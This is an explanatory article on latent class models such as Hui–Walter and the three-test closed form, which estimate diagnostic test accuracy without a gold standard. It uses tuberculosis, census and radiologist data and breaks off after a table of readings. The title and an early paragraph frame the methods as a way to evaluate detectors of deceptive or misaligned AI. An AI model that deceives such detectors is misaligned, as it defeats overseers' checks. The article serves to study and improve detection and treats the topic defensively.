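# Latent class models for estimating the accuracy of imperfect tests without a gold standard, and their use for AI misalignment detectors

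## Measuring a test's accuracy when no test is perfect

A latent class model is a statistical model that sorts cases into groups nobody can observe directly. When researchers evaluate diagnostic tests, they usually use two groups, people who have a condition and people who do not. The model estimates the accuracy of several imperfect tests from how often their results agree and disagree. Epidemiologists and veterinary researchers use these models when no available test is accurate enough to be treated as the truth.

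Developers of misalignment detectors, which flag an AI system's output or internal state as deceptive or otherwise misaligned, face the same difficulty. To learn how often a detector misses deception, they need cases whose true status they already know, but trustworthy labels for deception are scarce. They usually rely instead on the judgement of a human reviewer or a second model, which can also be wrong.

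### Sensitivity, specificity and the gold standard

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a test with a yes-or-no result. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the test is positive when the condition is present. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that the test is negative when the condition is absent, so the false-positive rate is 1 − Sp. An example in the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), advice from the US Food and Drug Administration to makers of medical tests, has 220 people whose true status the investigators know:

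| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 44 | 1 | 45 |
| New test negative | 7 | 168 | 175 |
| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

The test is positive for 44 of the 51 people with the condition, a sensitivity (Se) of 86.3%, and negative for 168 of the 169 without it, a specificity (Sp) of 99.4%. The prevalence (π), the share of the population with the condition, is 51/220, or 23.2%. Informativeness, J = Se + Sp − 1, also called Youden's index, summarizes in one number how well the test separates the two groups. Here it is 0.86. A perfect test has J = 1, and a useless test, which is positive equally often in people with and without the condition, has J = 0.

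The columns of that table require a gold standard, a reference test that is never wrong or that investigators treat as never wrong. Tests that are truly never wrong are rare. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) points out that even biopsy and autopsy can err. The more accurate procedures also tend to be expensive or invasive. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) cites a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) therefore calls whatever benchmark a study uses a reference standard, and calls it a gold standard only if its sensitivity and specificity are both 100%.

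### Treating an imperfect reference as perfect

Suppose a new test has Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.90, the reference has Se = 0.60 and Sp = 0.95, and 10% of a population of 10,000 has the condition. Subtil and colleagues chose these values to resemble studies of chlamydia, tuberculosis and pneumonia. Suppose also that the two tests are conditionally independent, meaning that among people with the same true status, one test's result carries no information about the other's. This would hold for a blood test that fails because of a bad batch of reagent and an X-ray that fails because a tired reader overlooks a shadow, since neither failure makes the other more likely.

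Under conditional independence the probabilities within each group simply multiply. Of the 1,000 people with the condition, both tests are positive in 0.90 × 0.60 × 1,000 = 540. Of the 9,000 without it, both are positive in 0.10 × 0.05 × 9,000 = 45. The remaining cells follow in the same way:

| New test | Reference | With condition | Without condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 540 | 45 | 585 |
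| + | − | 360 | 855 | 1,215 |
| − | + | 60 | 405 | 465 |
| − | − | 40 | 7,695 | 7,735 |

An investigator sees only the last column. The reference is positive in 1,050 people, and the new test is positive in 585 of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 585/1,050, or 55.7%, although its true sensitivity is 90%. Its apparent specificity is 7,735/8,950, or 86.4%. The apparent sensitivity is so low because the reference wrongly flags 450 healthy people. The new test correctly clears 405 of them, but the investigator counts those correct results as misses.

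Subtil and colleagues give the general formulas. Writing R for the reference, and J for the informativeness of the new test:

apparent Se = Se − (1 − π)(1 − Sp_R) J / P(R positive)

apparent Sp = Sp − π(1 − Se_R) J / P(R negative)

Both corrections are subtractions, so if the errors are independent, an imperfect reference can only make a useful new test look worse, by an amount that grows with J. The new test's sensitivity is underestimated because the reference's specificity is imperfect. A reference that never raised a false alarm would give the correct figure, 90%, even if it missed most of the cases. Prevalence also has a large effect. With the same two tests, the apparent sensitivity is 83.8% when half the population has the condition and 18.6% when one person in a hundred does. A larger study would make the wrong figure more precise but would not remove the bias.

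The direction of the error can reverse if the tests tend to fail on the same people, a point that *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* makes about imaging. In the FDA example, the same 220 people also receive a second, imperfect test. It is positive in 44 of them, and the new test is positive in 40 of those 44, so the new test's apparent sensitivity is 90.9%, above the true 86.3%. Among the 51 people who have the condition, the new test misses 7 and the comparison test misses 11. If the misses were unrelated, both tests would miss about 1.5 of the same people, but in the example they both miss six. The comparison test's positives therefore exclude the hardest cases, and the new test is assessed mostly on easy ones.

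This is conditional dependence, which means that among cases of the same true status, the tests still agree or disagree more often than chance would predict. For example, when someone takes two home antigen tests on the first day of an infection, there is little virus in the nose, so both come out negative and the second result adds almost no information. Subtil and colleagues list two causes of such shared errors: tests having a similar biological basis, and severe disease being easier to detect. They add that dependence can also be negative, as when each test detects a different subgroup of patients and misses those the other detects.

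### Composite standards and discrepant analysis

One way to compensate for an imperfect reference test is to combine it with others. A composite reference standard is a fixed rule that turns the results of two or more tests into a single verdict for each patient. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues) describes a study of trichomoniasis, a parasitic infection, whose investigators believed that the traditional culture test missed some cases. They counted a patient as infected if either culture or microscopy was positive. This "or" rule raises the sensitivity of the reference and lowers its specificity. An "and" rule, which requires both tests to be positive, does the reverse.

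Add to the running example a second reference test, again with Se = 0.60 and Sp = 0.95 and with errors unrelated to those of the other two. The formulas of Subtil and colleagues then give these results for the new test, whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%:

| Benchmark for the new test | Apparent Se | Apparent Sp |
|---|---|---|
| First reference alone | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Composite, "or" rule | 49.1% | 88.5% |
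| Composite, "and" rule | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| Discrepant analysis | 93.8% | 89.5% |

The "or" rule makes the estimate of sensitivity worse than a single reference did, because it combines the false alarms of both components. The "and" rule corrects most of the error in the sensitivity estimate but makes the specificity estimate slightly worse. To pick the right rule, an investigator would need to know which kind of error dominated, which is close to knowing the error rates already. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) showed that the common "or" rule is sure to improve on a single reference only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite is conditionally independent of the new test. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) showed that adding tests can make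 a composite less accurate and that its estimates shift with prevalence, so two studies may not be comparable. The paper attributes both problems to the way a composite forces each patient into a category and then ignores the uncertainty of that decision.

A composite must also leave out the test under evaluation. *When Diagnosis Meets Reality*, a study of malaria diagnosis in Saudi Arabia, assessed a genetic test against a composite that was positive whenever that same test or microscopy was positive. Under such a rule the genetic test cannot register a false positive, whatever its real specificity. (The published table nevertheless lists a specificity of 75%, which the stated rule does not allow.)

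Discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution, also makes the new test part of the benchmark used to judge it, but less visibly. Investigators compare the new test with an imperfect reference, accept the results on which the two agree as true, and use a third test, the resolver, to settle the disagreements. The method is appealing because it needs few extra tests and uses them only on cases that must contain an error.

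The error comes from the cases that nobody retests, where the two tests agree. In the FDA example, the new test and the comparison test disagree on nine people, and a perfect resolver finds the new test right in eight of them. Revising the table to match raises the new test's apparent sensitivity to 45/46, or 97.8%, and its apparent specificity to 100%. The true figures are 86.3% and 99.4%. Both tests were wrong on seven other people, six of them ill, and those results remain in the table as correct because the tests agreed.

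Discrepant analysis can greatly inflate a test's apparent sensitivity. Suppose the new test in the running example is replaced by a coin toss that is positive half the time for everybody. Against the first reference alone, the coin has an apparent sensitivity of 50%. After discrepant analysis, with the second reference as resolver, its apparent sensitivity is 82%. The figure rises because only disagreements between the coin and the first reference are rechecked, so the second reference can turn a disagreement into a match but can't overturn a match.

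The practice nevertheless persists. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, a multicentre study in Chinese hospitals, compared two laboratory assays for chlamydia and used DNA sequencing to settle disagreements between them. It reported a sensitivity of 100.0% on urine samples for one of the assays, which relies on the assumption that the two never missed the same infection.

*Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* is less critical of discrepant analysis. It found that, under conditions typical of chlamydia testing, the method biased specificity only slightly, and generally less than a plain comparison with culture did. The sensitivity estimates, though, depended critically on whether the specificity of culture was exactly 100% or a little below. Subtil and colleagues also found the method closer to the truth than simpler alternatives across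 most of their example, as the table above suggests. But that result depends on the error rates in the example, and an investigator without a gold standard does not know whether their own tests have similar ones. The FDA advises against using the revised table at all, and says that unbiased estimates require applying a true reference standard to at least some of the cases where the tests agree.

### Correcting prevalence with the Rogan–Gladen formula

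Sometimes the quantity of interest is how common the condition is, and the accuracy of the test matters only as a means to that end. The share of positive results is a poor answer, as Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Positives come from two sources, so if p is the share of positive results,

p = π Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp).

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

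π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (p + Sp − 1) / J.

In the running example, the new test is positive in 1,800 of 10,000 people, or 18%, which is nearly double the true prevalence. The formula recovers the true prevalence of 10%: (0.18 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 0.10.

The formula needs Se and Sp as inputs, and a small error in Sp can change the estimate greatly. If the true specificity is 0.90 but the investigator assumes 0.95, the estimate becomes 15%. An assumed specificity of 0.85 gives 4%, and 0.80 gives a negative estimate. Walter and Irwig note that the formula can give negative values, and Bristol Vaccine Centre's *single test*, a guide to software for the calculation, shows that the formula gives sensible answers only when the share of positives lies between 1 − Sp and Se.

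Using error rates measured against an imperfect reference does not solve this problem. With the apparent values from the running example, 55.7% and 86.4%, the formula gives 10.5%, which is exactly the share of people in whom the reference was positive. This is close to the true share only because the reference's 400 missed cases and 450 false alarms almost cancel. Other formulas correct the new test's sensitivity and specificity for errors in the reference (Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found seven such methods), but they also require the reference's accuracy as an input.

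### Agreement as evidence

Latent class models treat every test as fallible and estimate all the error rates together. They use agreement between tests with unrelated errors as evidence about the truth. Walter and Irwig give data from three radiologists who independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. The radiologists found it in 88, 116 and 85 men. If they had picked films at random, all three would be expected to pick the same man less than once. They did so 34 times. Something in the films must have led them to the same men, and the natural candidate is the disease. Once agreement has indicated the likely cases, a reader who often departs from it is probably less accurate.

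The inference depends on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. Radiologists who trained together may all mistake the same harmless shadow for disease, and their agreement would then look just like that of accurate readers.

Even if their errors are unrelated, two tests applied to one population don't provide enough information to estimate their accuracy. There are five unknowns, the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity, but the four totals in the running example provide only three independent numbers because they must add up to 10,000. The totals are exactly consistent with the true values, but they are also exactly consistent with a population in which the reference is perfect, the prevalence is 10.5% and the new test catches only 55.7% of cases. The FDA says of such a comparison that "there is no statistical solution" to the question of which test is wrong. The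 Hui–Walter model adds the missing information by using results from the same two tests in a second population with a different prevalence.

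## Two tests in two populations: the Hui–Walter model

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, assumed that the prevalence differs between the two populations, that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both, and that the two tests are conditionally independent.

Suppose investigators take the new test and the reference from the running example to a second population of 10,000, in which half the people have the condition:

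| New test | Reference | Population A (10% prevalence) | Population B (50% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 585 | 2,725 |
| + | − | 1,215 | 2,275 |
| − | + | 465 | 525 |
| − | − | 7,735 | 4,475 |

Population A's totals fit equally well if the reference is perfect and the new test has a sensitivity of 55.7%, but population B's totals make that explanation less plausible. If the reference were perfect, the new test would catch 2,725 of the 3,250 cases in population B, or 83.8%, so its sensitivity would be 28 percentage points higher there than in population A. An investigator who assumes that sensitivity is the same in both populations can reject this explanation, but without that assumption the second population would not help.

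### Counting equations and unknowns

Each population gives three proportions that are free to vary, so two populations give six. The model has six unknowns: π in each population, and Se and Sp for each test.

If the tests' accuracy could differ between populations, two populations would give ten unknowns, and each further population would add five more but only three free proportions. If the accuracy is shared, each further population still adds three free proportions but only one unknown, its prevalence. For R tests in S populations, Hui and Walter count (2^R − 1)S free proportions and 2R + S unknowns. Two tests in three populations therefore give nine free proportions and seven unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for checking whether the model fits.

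With two tests and two populations, the model has as many parameters as the data have degrees of freedom. It will therefore normally reproduce the observed table exactly, whether or not its assumptions are true, so a perfect fit is no evidence for it. Equal counts also don't guarantee a unique solution. The general theory of identifiability deals with that question, but for this model we can check by solving the equations.

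### Solving for the error rates

The solution needs two facts. The first is the relation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction, rearranged. In a population with prevalence π, a test's positive rate is

(1 − Sp) + π J.

In a population with no disease, the positive rate is just the false-positive rate, and it climbs in proportion to J as prevalence rises. Write Δ for the difference in prevalence, π_B − π_A. Subtracting one population's positive rate from the other's removes the false positives and leaves

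d = Δ J

for each test. The new test's positive rate goes from 18% to 50%, so d₁ = 0.32, and the reference's goes from 10.5% to 32.5%, so d₂ = 0.22. This already shows that the new test is the more informative of the two, by a ratio of 32 to 22. It doesn't show how good either of them is, because a weak test and a wide gap in prevalence give the same d as a strong test and a narrow gap.

The second fact concerns agreement. The covariance of the two tests is the share of people positive on both, minus the share expected if the results were unrelated. Under conditional independence the share positive on both is π Se₁Se₂ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂). Subtracting the product of the two positive rates and collecting terms gives

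c = π(1 − π) J₁J₂.

The tests agree more often than they would by chance only because both respond to the disease. The factor π(1 − π) measures how much disease status varies in the population, and each J measures how strongly a test responds to it. If everyone is healthy or everyone is ill, the covariance is zero however good the tests are. In the example, the covariances are c_A = 0.0585 − 0.18 × 0.105 = 0.0396 and c_B = 0.2725 − 0.50 × 0.325 = 0.11.

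Dividing each covariance by d₁d₂ cancels both J's and leaves only the prevalences:

k_A = c_A / (d₁d₂) = π_A(1 − π_A) / Δ²

k_B = c_B / (d₁d₂) = π_B(1 − π_B) / Δ²

These are two equations in two unknowns. Subtracting the first from the second gives π_A + π_B = 1 − (k_B − k_A)Δ, and adding them and substituting that result gives

Δ² = 1 / [1 + 2(k_A + k_B) + (k_B − k_A)²].

For the example, k_A = 0.0396/0.0704 = 0.5625 and k_B = 0.11/0.0704 = 1.5625, so Δ² = 1/6.25 and Δ = 0.4. The two prevalences add up to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and differ by 0.4, so they are 0.1 and 0.5. J is 0.32/0.4 = 0.80 for the new test and 0.22/0.4 = 0.55 for the reference. The new test's false-positive rate is 0.18 − 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.10, and its sensitivity is 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90. The same steps give a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95 for the reference, and none of these calculations uses anyone's true status.

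### The tuberculosis data

Hui and Walter applied their model to two tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Their first population was a school district in the southern United States and their second was the Missouri State Sanatorium.

| Mantoux | Tine | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 14 | 887 |
| + | − | 4 | 31 |
| − | + | 9 | 37 |
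| − | − | 528 | 367 |
| Total | | 555 | 1,322 |

The positive rates are 3.2% and 69.4% for the Mantoux test and 4.1% and 69.9% for the Tine test, so d₁ = 0.662 and d₂ = 0.657. The covariances are 0.0239 in the school district and 0.1856 in the sanatorium. The formulas above then give Δ = 0.690 and the same estimates that Hui and Walter reported. Their standard errors are in brackets, in percentage points:

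| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Prevalence, school district | 2.7% (0.7) |
| Prevalence, sanatorium | 71.7% (1.3) |
| Mantoux false-negative rate | 3.4% (0.7) |
| Tine false-negative rate | 3.1% (0.6) |
| Mantoux false-positive rate | 0.7% (0.4) |
| Tine false-positive rate | 1.6% (0.6) |

The estimates of the false-positive rates come mostly from the school district, and those of the false-negative rates come mostly from the sanatorium. In the school district the tests disagreed on 13 people, and under the fitted model about 12 of these disagreements were due to false positives, as one would expect where hardly anyone is infected. In the sanatorium they disagreed on 68 people, and about 60 of these disagreements were due to missed infections.

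Greenberg and Jekel had suggested a shortcut based on the same idea in 1969. Investigators would treat the standard test as perfect, measure the new test's false positives where disease is rare, and measure its false negatives where disease is common. Hui and Walter tried this on their own data and got a false-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-negative rate of 3.4% for the Tine test, close to the model's 1.6% and 3.1%. They concluded that the shortcut is adequate when prevalences are this extreme. The model therefore barely improves on ignoring the standard test's errors in the tuberculosis data. It helps more when the populations' prevalences are closer together. In the running example, the shortcut would put the new test's false-positive rate at 13.6% and its false-negative rate at 16.2%, when both are really 10%.

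Hui and Walter checked the model's estimates against 362 patients with pulmonary tuberculosis confirmed by a positive bacterial culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%, with standard errors of about 0.9 points. The model had estimated 3.4% and 3.1%. This agreement supports the model, since its estimates made no use of the culture results. But the figures come from the same 1962 publication as the sanatorium data, so the two sets of patients may overlap. The standard errors are also large enough that true miss rates from about 1% to 5% would be consistent with the results. And because all these patients had the disease, the check doesn't measure false positives.

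The choice of tests is odd, because Hui and Walter defend conditional independence as reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. The Mantoux and Tine tests are both skin tests on the arm, and both count as positive if there is a hard swelling above a set size after 48 hours. An infected patient whose immune system reacts weakly could easily test negative on both. Under the fitted model, only about one of the 367 sanatorium patients who tested negative on both was infected. If ten or twenty were infected, we could not tell from the table, and the model would overestimate both sensitivities.

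### The mirror solution

The formula above gives Δ², and the derivation took the positive root. The negative root gives a second set of estimates that fits the data equally well. In the tuberculosis example, the second set puts the infection rate at 97.3% among the schoolchildren and 28.3% among the sanatorium patients, and the Mantoux test's sensitivity at 0.7% and specificity at 3.4%.

This mirror solution is the first one with the labels "diseased" and "healthy" swapped. Each π becomes 1 − π, each test's sensitivity swaps with its false-positive rate, and each J changes sign. The two solutions fit the data equally well because the model only divides people into two groups, and the test results don't show which group is diseased.

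Hui and Walter exclude the mirror solution by requiring that J be greater than 0 for the standard test, a mild requirement for any test in practical use. One such constraint is enough when the tests are positively correlated, because J₁ and J₂ must then have the same sign. Knowing which population has more disease would also work, because the sign of Δ determines the sign of J through d = ΔJ. This can be known without a statistical model. For example, tuberculosis is more common in a sanatorium than in a school.

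The problem causes more trouble in modern software, which often estimates the model by drawing thousands of random samples of plausible parameter values. If the sampler moves between the two solutions, the estimated sensitivity is a meaningless average of 96.6% and 0.7%. In *Diagnostic test evaluation*, a poster on common difficulties in fitting these models, Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend constraining J to be above zero for every test.

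### When the two prevalences are close

If the prevalences are equal, Δ is zero and both populations have the same expected table. The second population then only increases the sample size, and infinitely many answers fit. If the prevalences are close but not equal, the answer is unique in principle but very unstable, because J = d/Δ is the ratio of two small numbers.

Suppose population B in the running example had a prevalence of 12%, and the investigators tested 1,000 people in each population. The new test's positive rate would be 18% in population A and 19.6% in population B, a difference of 1.6 points with a standard error of 1.7 points. In about one study in six, chance alone would make positive results more common in population A, despite its lower prevalence. If population B's prevalence were 50%, the difference would be 32 points, with a standard error of 2.0 points.

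A study needs many more people when the two populations have similar prevalences. *Chapter 15 Sample size*, part of a course on latent class models for diagnostic tests, gives an example in which both tests have Se = Sp = 0.90 and the first population has a prevalence of 10%. The aim is to estimate one test's accuracy with a 95% interval less than 20 points wide. This takes 218 people if the second population has a prevalence of 70%, but 14,356 if its prevalence is 20%.

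Toft, Jørgensen and Højsgaard (2005), in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, also showed by simulation that the precision of the estimates depends on how far apart the prevalences are. Investigators therefore have reason to look for populations whose prevalences differ as much as possible, but such populations are likely to differ in other ways too.

### When accuracy differs between the populations

A test's accuracy can vary with the population being tested. Patients in a hospital clinic tend to have more advanced disease than people found by screening, and advanced disease is easier to detect. Clinic patients without the disease are also more likely to test positive, since many of them have other conditions. Published studies tend to find higher sensitivity and lower specificity where a condition is more common. This is a problem for the Hui–Walter model, which needs prevalence to differ between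 the two populations while each test's accuracy stays the same.

Toft and colleagues simulated a test whose sensitivity differed between the populations. The estimate was biased towards the test's sensitivity in the population with more disease, because most of the diseased people in the data came from there. This imbalance is extreme in the tuberculosis study where, by the fitted model's estimates, about 950 of the roughly 960 infected people were in the sanatorium. If the Mantoux test missed a third of infected schoolchildren, the sensitivity estimate of 96.6% would hardly change.

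The estimate need not fall between the two true values. The table below applies the formulas to the running example with unlimited data. Only the new test's accuracy in population A changes; the reference keeps its accuracy in both populations, and the new test keeps Se = Sp = 90% in population B.

| New test's true accuracy in A | Hui–Walter estimate for the new test |
|---|---|
| Se 90%, Sp 90% | Se 90.0%, Sp 90.0% |
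| Se 70%, Sp 90% | Se 92.5%, Sp 90.0% |
| Se 90%, Sp 95% | Se 90.0%, Sp 95.6% |
| Se 70%, Sp 95% | Se 92.3%, Sp 95.5% |

In the last row, which follows the usual clinical pattern, the estimated sensitivity and specificity are both higher than the test achieves in either population. The positive rate now rises from A to B both because disease is more common and because the test is more likely to give a positive result for a given disease status. The model cannot represent the second effect, so the whole rise counts as evidence that the test is informative. As a result, the reference's estimated sensitivity drops from 60% to 56.7%. The model fits the data perfectly in all four rows.

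Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, tested the model on real data with known labels. They trained two classifiers on different columns of US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and used women and men as the two populations. The prevalences were well separated, at 11.0% and 30.5%, but the model still underestimated both classifiers' error rates. It estimated false-positive rates of 0.8% and 1.0%, when the true rates were 5.8% and 9.4%, and false-negative rates of 39.2% and 20.7%, when the true rates were 55.4% and 47.7%. None of the four 95% intervals contained the true value. Slote and Lee describe their results as promising for "rough order of magnitude estimates", but this is too favorable a description of the false-positive estimates, which were too low by a factor of seven to ten.

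Their published counts show that equal accuracy cannot have held. The second classifier, a random forest, flagged 158 of 2,126 women, or 7.4%. If J is above zero, a test's positive rate can never be lower than its false-positive rate, so any false-positive rate shared by both sexes had to be 7.4% or less. The true overall rate of 9.4% was out of reach from the start. The classifier must have raised false alarms less often among women than among men. Errors that the two classifiers had in common may have made matters worse. (Anyone who wants to reuse the paper's closed-form formulas should know that those for prevalence contain a misprint. In the running example they give 16.8% for population A instead of 10%.)

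Hui and Walter suggested dividing one large population by sex or age group. The census example shows that a convenient division may be a bad one, and some researchers have tried to check theirs. In *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis*, Marquetoux, Vignes and colleagues (2023) compared a blood test for antibodies (ELISA) with a genetic test of throat swabs (qPCR), using nearly 59,000 cattle samples from New Zealand's programme to eradicate the infection. They divided the cattle by island because animals seldom move between the North and South Islands and the outbreak was concentrated in the South. The estimated prevalences were about 2% and 7–8%, so close that only a very large sample could make the difference usable.

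Their check relied on the blood test giving a number, which the laboratory converts to a positive or negative result using a threshold. Raising the threshold should change the blood test's sensitivity and specificity, but it can't change how many cattle are infected or how well the swab test works. When they divided the cattle by island, the estimates behaved as expected. The blood test's sensitivity fell from 87% to 73% as the threshold rose from 60 to 90, while the swab test's stayed between 42% and 45%. When they divided the cattle by age or type of farm, the estimates for the swab test and the overall prevalence shifted with the threshold, so they rejected those divisions.

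This check is useful and needed no extra data, but it would not detect a problem if only the swab test worked differently on the two islands. The blood test's J would still cancel out of k_A and k_B, so the estimates would be wrong but would stay constant as the threshold moved.

Dividing a population by the result of a related test is even riskier. *Salmonella* surveillance in Danish pigs already classifies herds as infected or uninfected. *Development and evaluation of a bead-based Multiplexed Fluorescent ImmunoAssay (MFIA)* rejected that division because the surveillance status itself comes from an antibody test, and grouped the herds by biosecurity level instead. Pigs that wrongly test positive on one antibody test may well do so on another, and sorting by the first would put them in the "infected" group. The second test would then appear less specific in that group than elsewhere.

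*Large-scale evaluation of bacteriological-based method and qPCR performance for Brucellosis diagnosis* did divide its cattle and buffaloes by antibody status, which gave four populations. The division was better justified here because the two tests being evaluated, culture and qPCR, detect the bacterium rather than antibodies. It still assumes that each test is equally likely to detect an infected animal whether or not the animal has produced antibodies, which may not hold if the two groups are at different stages of infection.

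Sometimes investigators know in advance what will change a test's accuracy and can build it into the model. Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, planned a trial of a test for bovine tuberculosis in herds where some cattle would be vaccinated. Because vaccination can interfere with such tests, they gave each of two tests one sensitivity and specificity for vaccinated animals and another for unvaccinated ones. With eight accuracy figures and four prevalences, the model has twelve unknowns. The four populations, vaccinated and unvaccinated animals at high and at low prevalence, supply exactly twelve free proportions. This weakens the assumption of equal accuracy, but each test must still have the same sensitivity and specificity for vaccinated cattle at high prevalence as at low prevalence, and likewise for unvaccinated cattle.

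The same approach can't relax conditional independence with only two tests and two populations, because all six free proportions are already needed to estimate the six unknowns. Denwood and colleagues advise never including dependence terms in two-test models. Hui and Walter's count also suggests that a third test can replace the second population. Three tests divide a single population into eight cells, which supply seven free proportions for seven unknowns.

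## Three or more tests in one population

Investigators often have only one population to study. For *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, they recruited patients at health facilities in one informal settlement in Nairobi, and they used three typhoid tests because they had no second population. Walter and Irwig compare the unknowns with the free proportions for a single population:

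| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Free proportions | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |

In a single population, at least three tests are needed for the data to provide as many proportions as there are unknowns. With three tests, investigators who have several populations can estimate the tests' accuracy separately in each. They therefore do not need the assumption that failed in the census example, that each test has the same error rates in every population.

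Conditional independence must still hold, now for all three tests jointly. The Nairobi investigators thought it did because their tests have different targets. But two of the three detect antibodies, so a patient who has not yet produced any would probably test negative on both.

### The closed-form solution

Suppose 20% of a population of 10,000 has the condition, and three tests each have Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.90, so that J = 0.70:

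| Positive results | With condition | Without condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,024 | 8 | 1,032 |
| Two | 768 | 216 | 984 |
| One | 192 | 1,944 | 2,136 |
| None | 16 | 5,832 | 5,848 |

Investigators see only the totals. Because the three tests are equally accurate, the 984 people with two positive results split evenly among the three pairs of tests (328 each), and the 2,136 people with one positive result split evenly among the three tests (712 each).

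Write p₁ for the share of people positive on test 1, p₁₂ for the share positive on tests 1 and 2, and p₁₂₃ for the share positive on all three. A test's sensitivity is (1 − π)J above its overall positive rate, and its false-positive rate is πJ below it. Under conditional independence these departures multiply within each group. For two tests, averaging the product over the whole population gives the covariance from the Hui–Walter model, c₁₂ = π(1 − π) J₁J₂. Doing the same for three tests gives the three-way central moment. Its second term is negative because it multiplies three negative departures:

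t = π(1 − π)³ J₁J₂J₃ − (1 − π)π³ J₁J₂J₃ = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) J₁J₂J₃

Investigators can calculate t from the observed shares:

t = p₁₂₃ − p₁₂p₃ − p₁₃p₂ − p₂₃p₁ + 2p₁p₂p₃

Each J appears twice in the product of the three covariances and once in t. Dividing t by the square root of that product cancels every J and leaves only the prevalence:

V = t / √(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π))

Squaring gives V² = 1/[π(1 − π)] − 4, so π(1 − π) = 1/(4 + V²) and

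π = ½ [1 − V / √(4 + V²)].

With the prevalence known, the covariances give each test's informativeness. For test 1,

J₁ = √( c₁₂c₁₃ / [c₂₃ π(1 − π)] ),

and the error rates follow from 1 − Sp = p − πJ and Se = p + (1 − π)J.

In the example, each test is positive in 24% of people, each pair is positive together in 13.6%, and all three are positive together in 10.32%. Every covariance is therefore 0.136 − 0.24² = 0.0784, and the three-way moment is 0.1032 − 3 × 0.136 × 0.24 + 2 × 0.24³ = 0.0329. Then V = 0.0329/0.0784^1.5 = 1.5, and π = ½(1 − 1.5/2.5) = 0.2. Each J is √(0.0784/0.16) = 0.7. The false-positive rate is 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.10, and the sensitivity is 0.10 + 0.7 = 0.80.

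The calculation depends on the count of people positive on all three tests. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) points out that agreement between pairs of tests is not enough. If the prevalence were 30% and each test had a sensitivity of 66.8% and a specificity of 94.3%, every two-test table in the example would be the same, but 894 people would be positive on all three tests instead of 1,032.

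Pairwise covariances are still enough to rank the tests. The ratio J₁/J₂ equals c₁₃/c₂₃ at any prevalence, and *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) uses this relation to rank any number of classifiers. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) added the three-way moment to estimate sensitivities and specificities. With more than three tests, each set of three gives an equation for the prevalence, and the method fits all these equations together by least squares.

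### The formulas of Pepe and Janes

Pepe and Janes (2005) derived the three-test solution in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* to show epidemiologists how the estimates relate to the data, since most people get them from software that doesn't show this. The sensitivity of test 1 is p₁ + √C₁ √((1 − π)/π), where C₁ = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃. If the test were useless, its sensitivity would equal its overall positive rate, p₁. Agreement with the other two tests raises the estimate above p₁, by an amount that depends on how well those two agree with each other.

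The working paper misprints two of the formulas. It divides each covariance in C by the product of the two positive rates, which would give the tests in the example a sensitivity of 257%. A step in the paper's appendix correctly uses the undivided covariances. The formula for prevalence has a plus sign where it should have a minus. The correct formula, ½ ± √(¼ − 1/(4 + V²)), gives 20% or 80% in the example, while the printed version gives 114% or −14%. With both corrections, the formulas reproduce the estimates that Pepe and Janes report for three hearing tests.

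Pepe and Janes had no intuitive explanation for why the prevalence should depend only on V, but one explanation is that V is the skewness of the true disease status. If a condition is rare, a few people lie far above the average and many lie slightly below it, so V is large and positive. At a prevalence of 50%, the two groups balance and V is zero. Under conditional independence, this skewness carries over to the test results, and dividing by the covariances removes the effect of the tests' accuracy.

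### Three radiologists and a majority vote

The three radiologists who examined 1,692 asbestos workers provide a real example. Walter and Irwig report how many men had each pattern of readings:

| Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | 1,513 |
| − | − | + | 21 |
| − | + | − | 59 |
| − | + | + | 11 |
| + | − | − | 23 |
| + | − | + | 19 |
| + | + | − | 12 |
| + | + | + | 34 |

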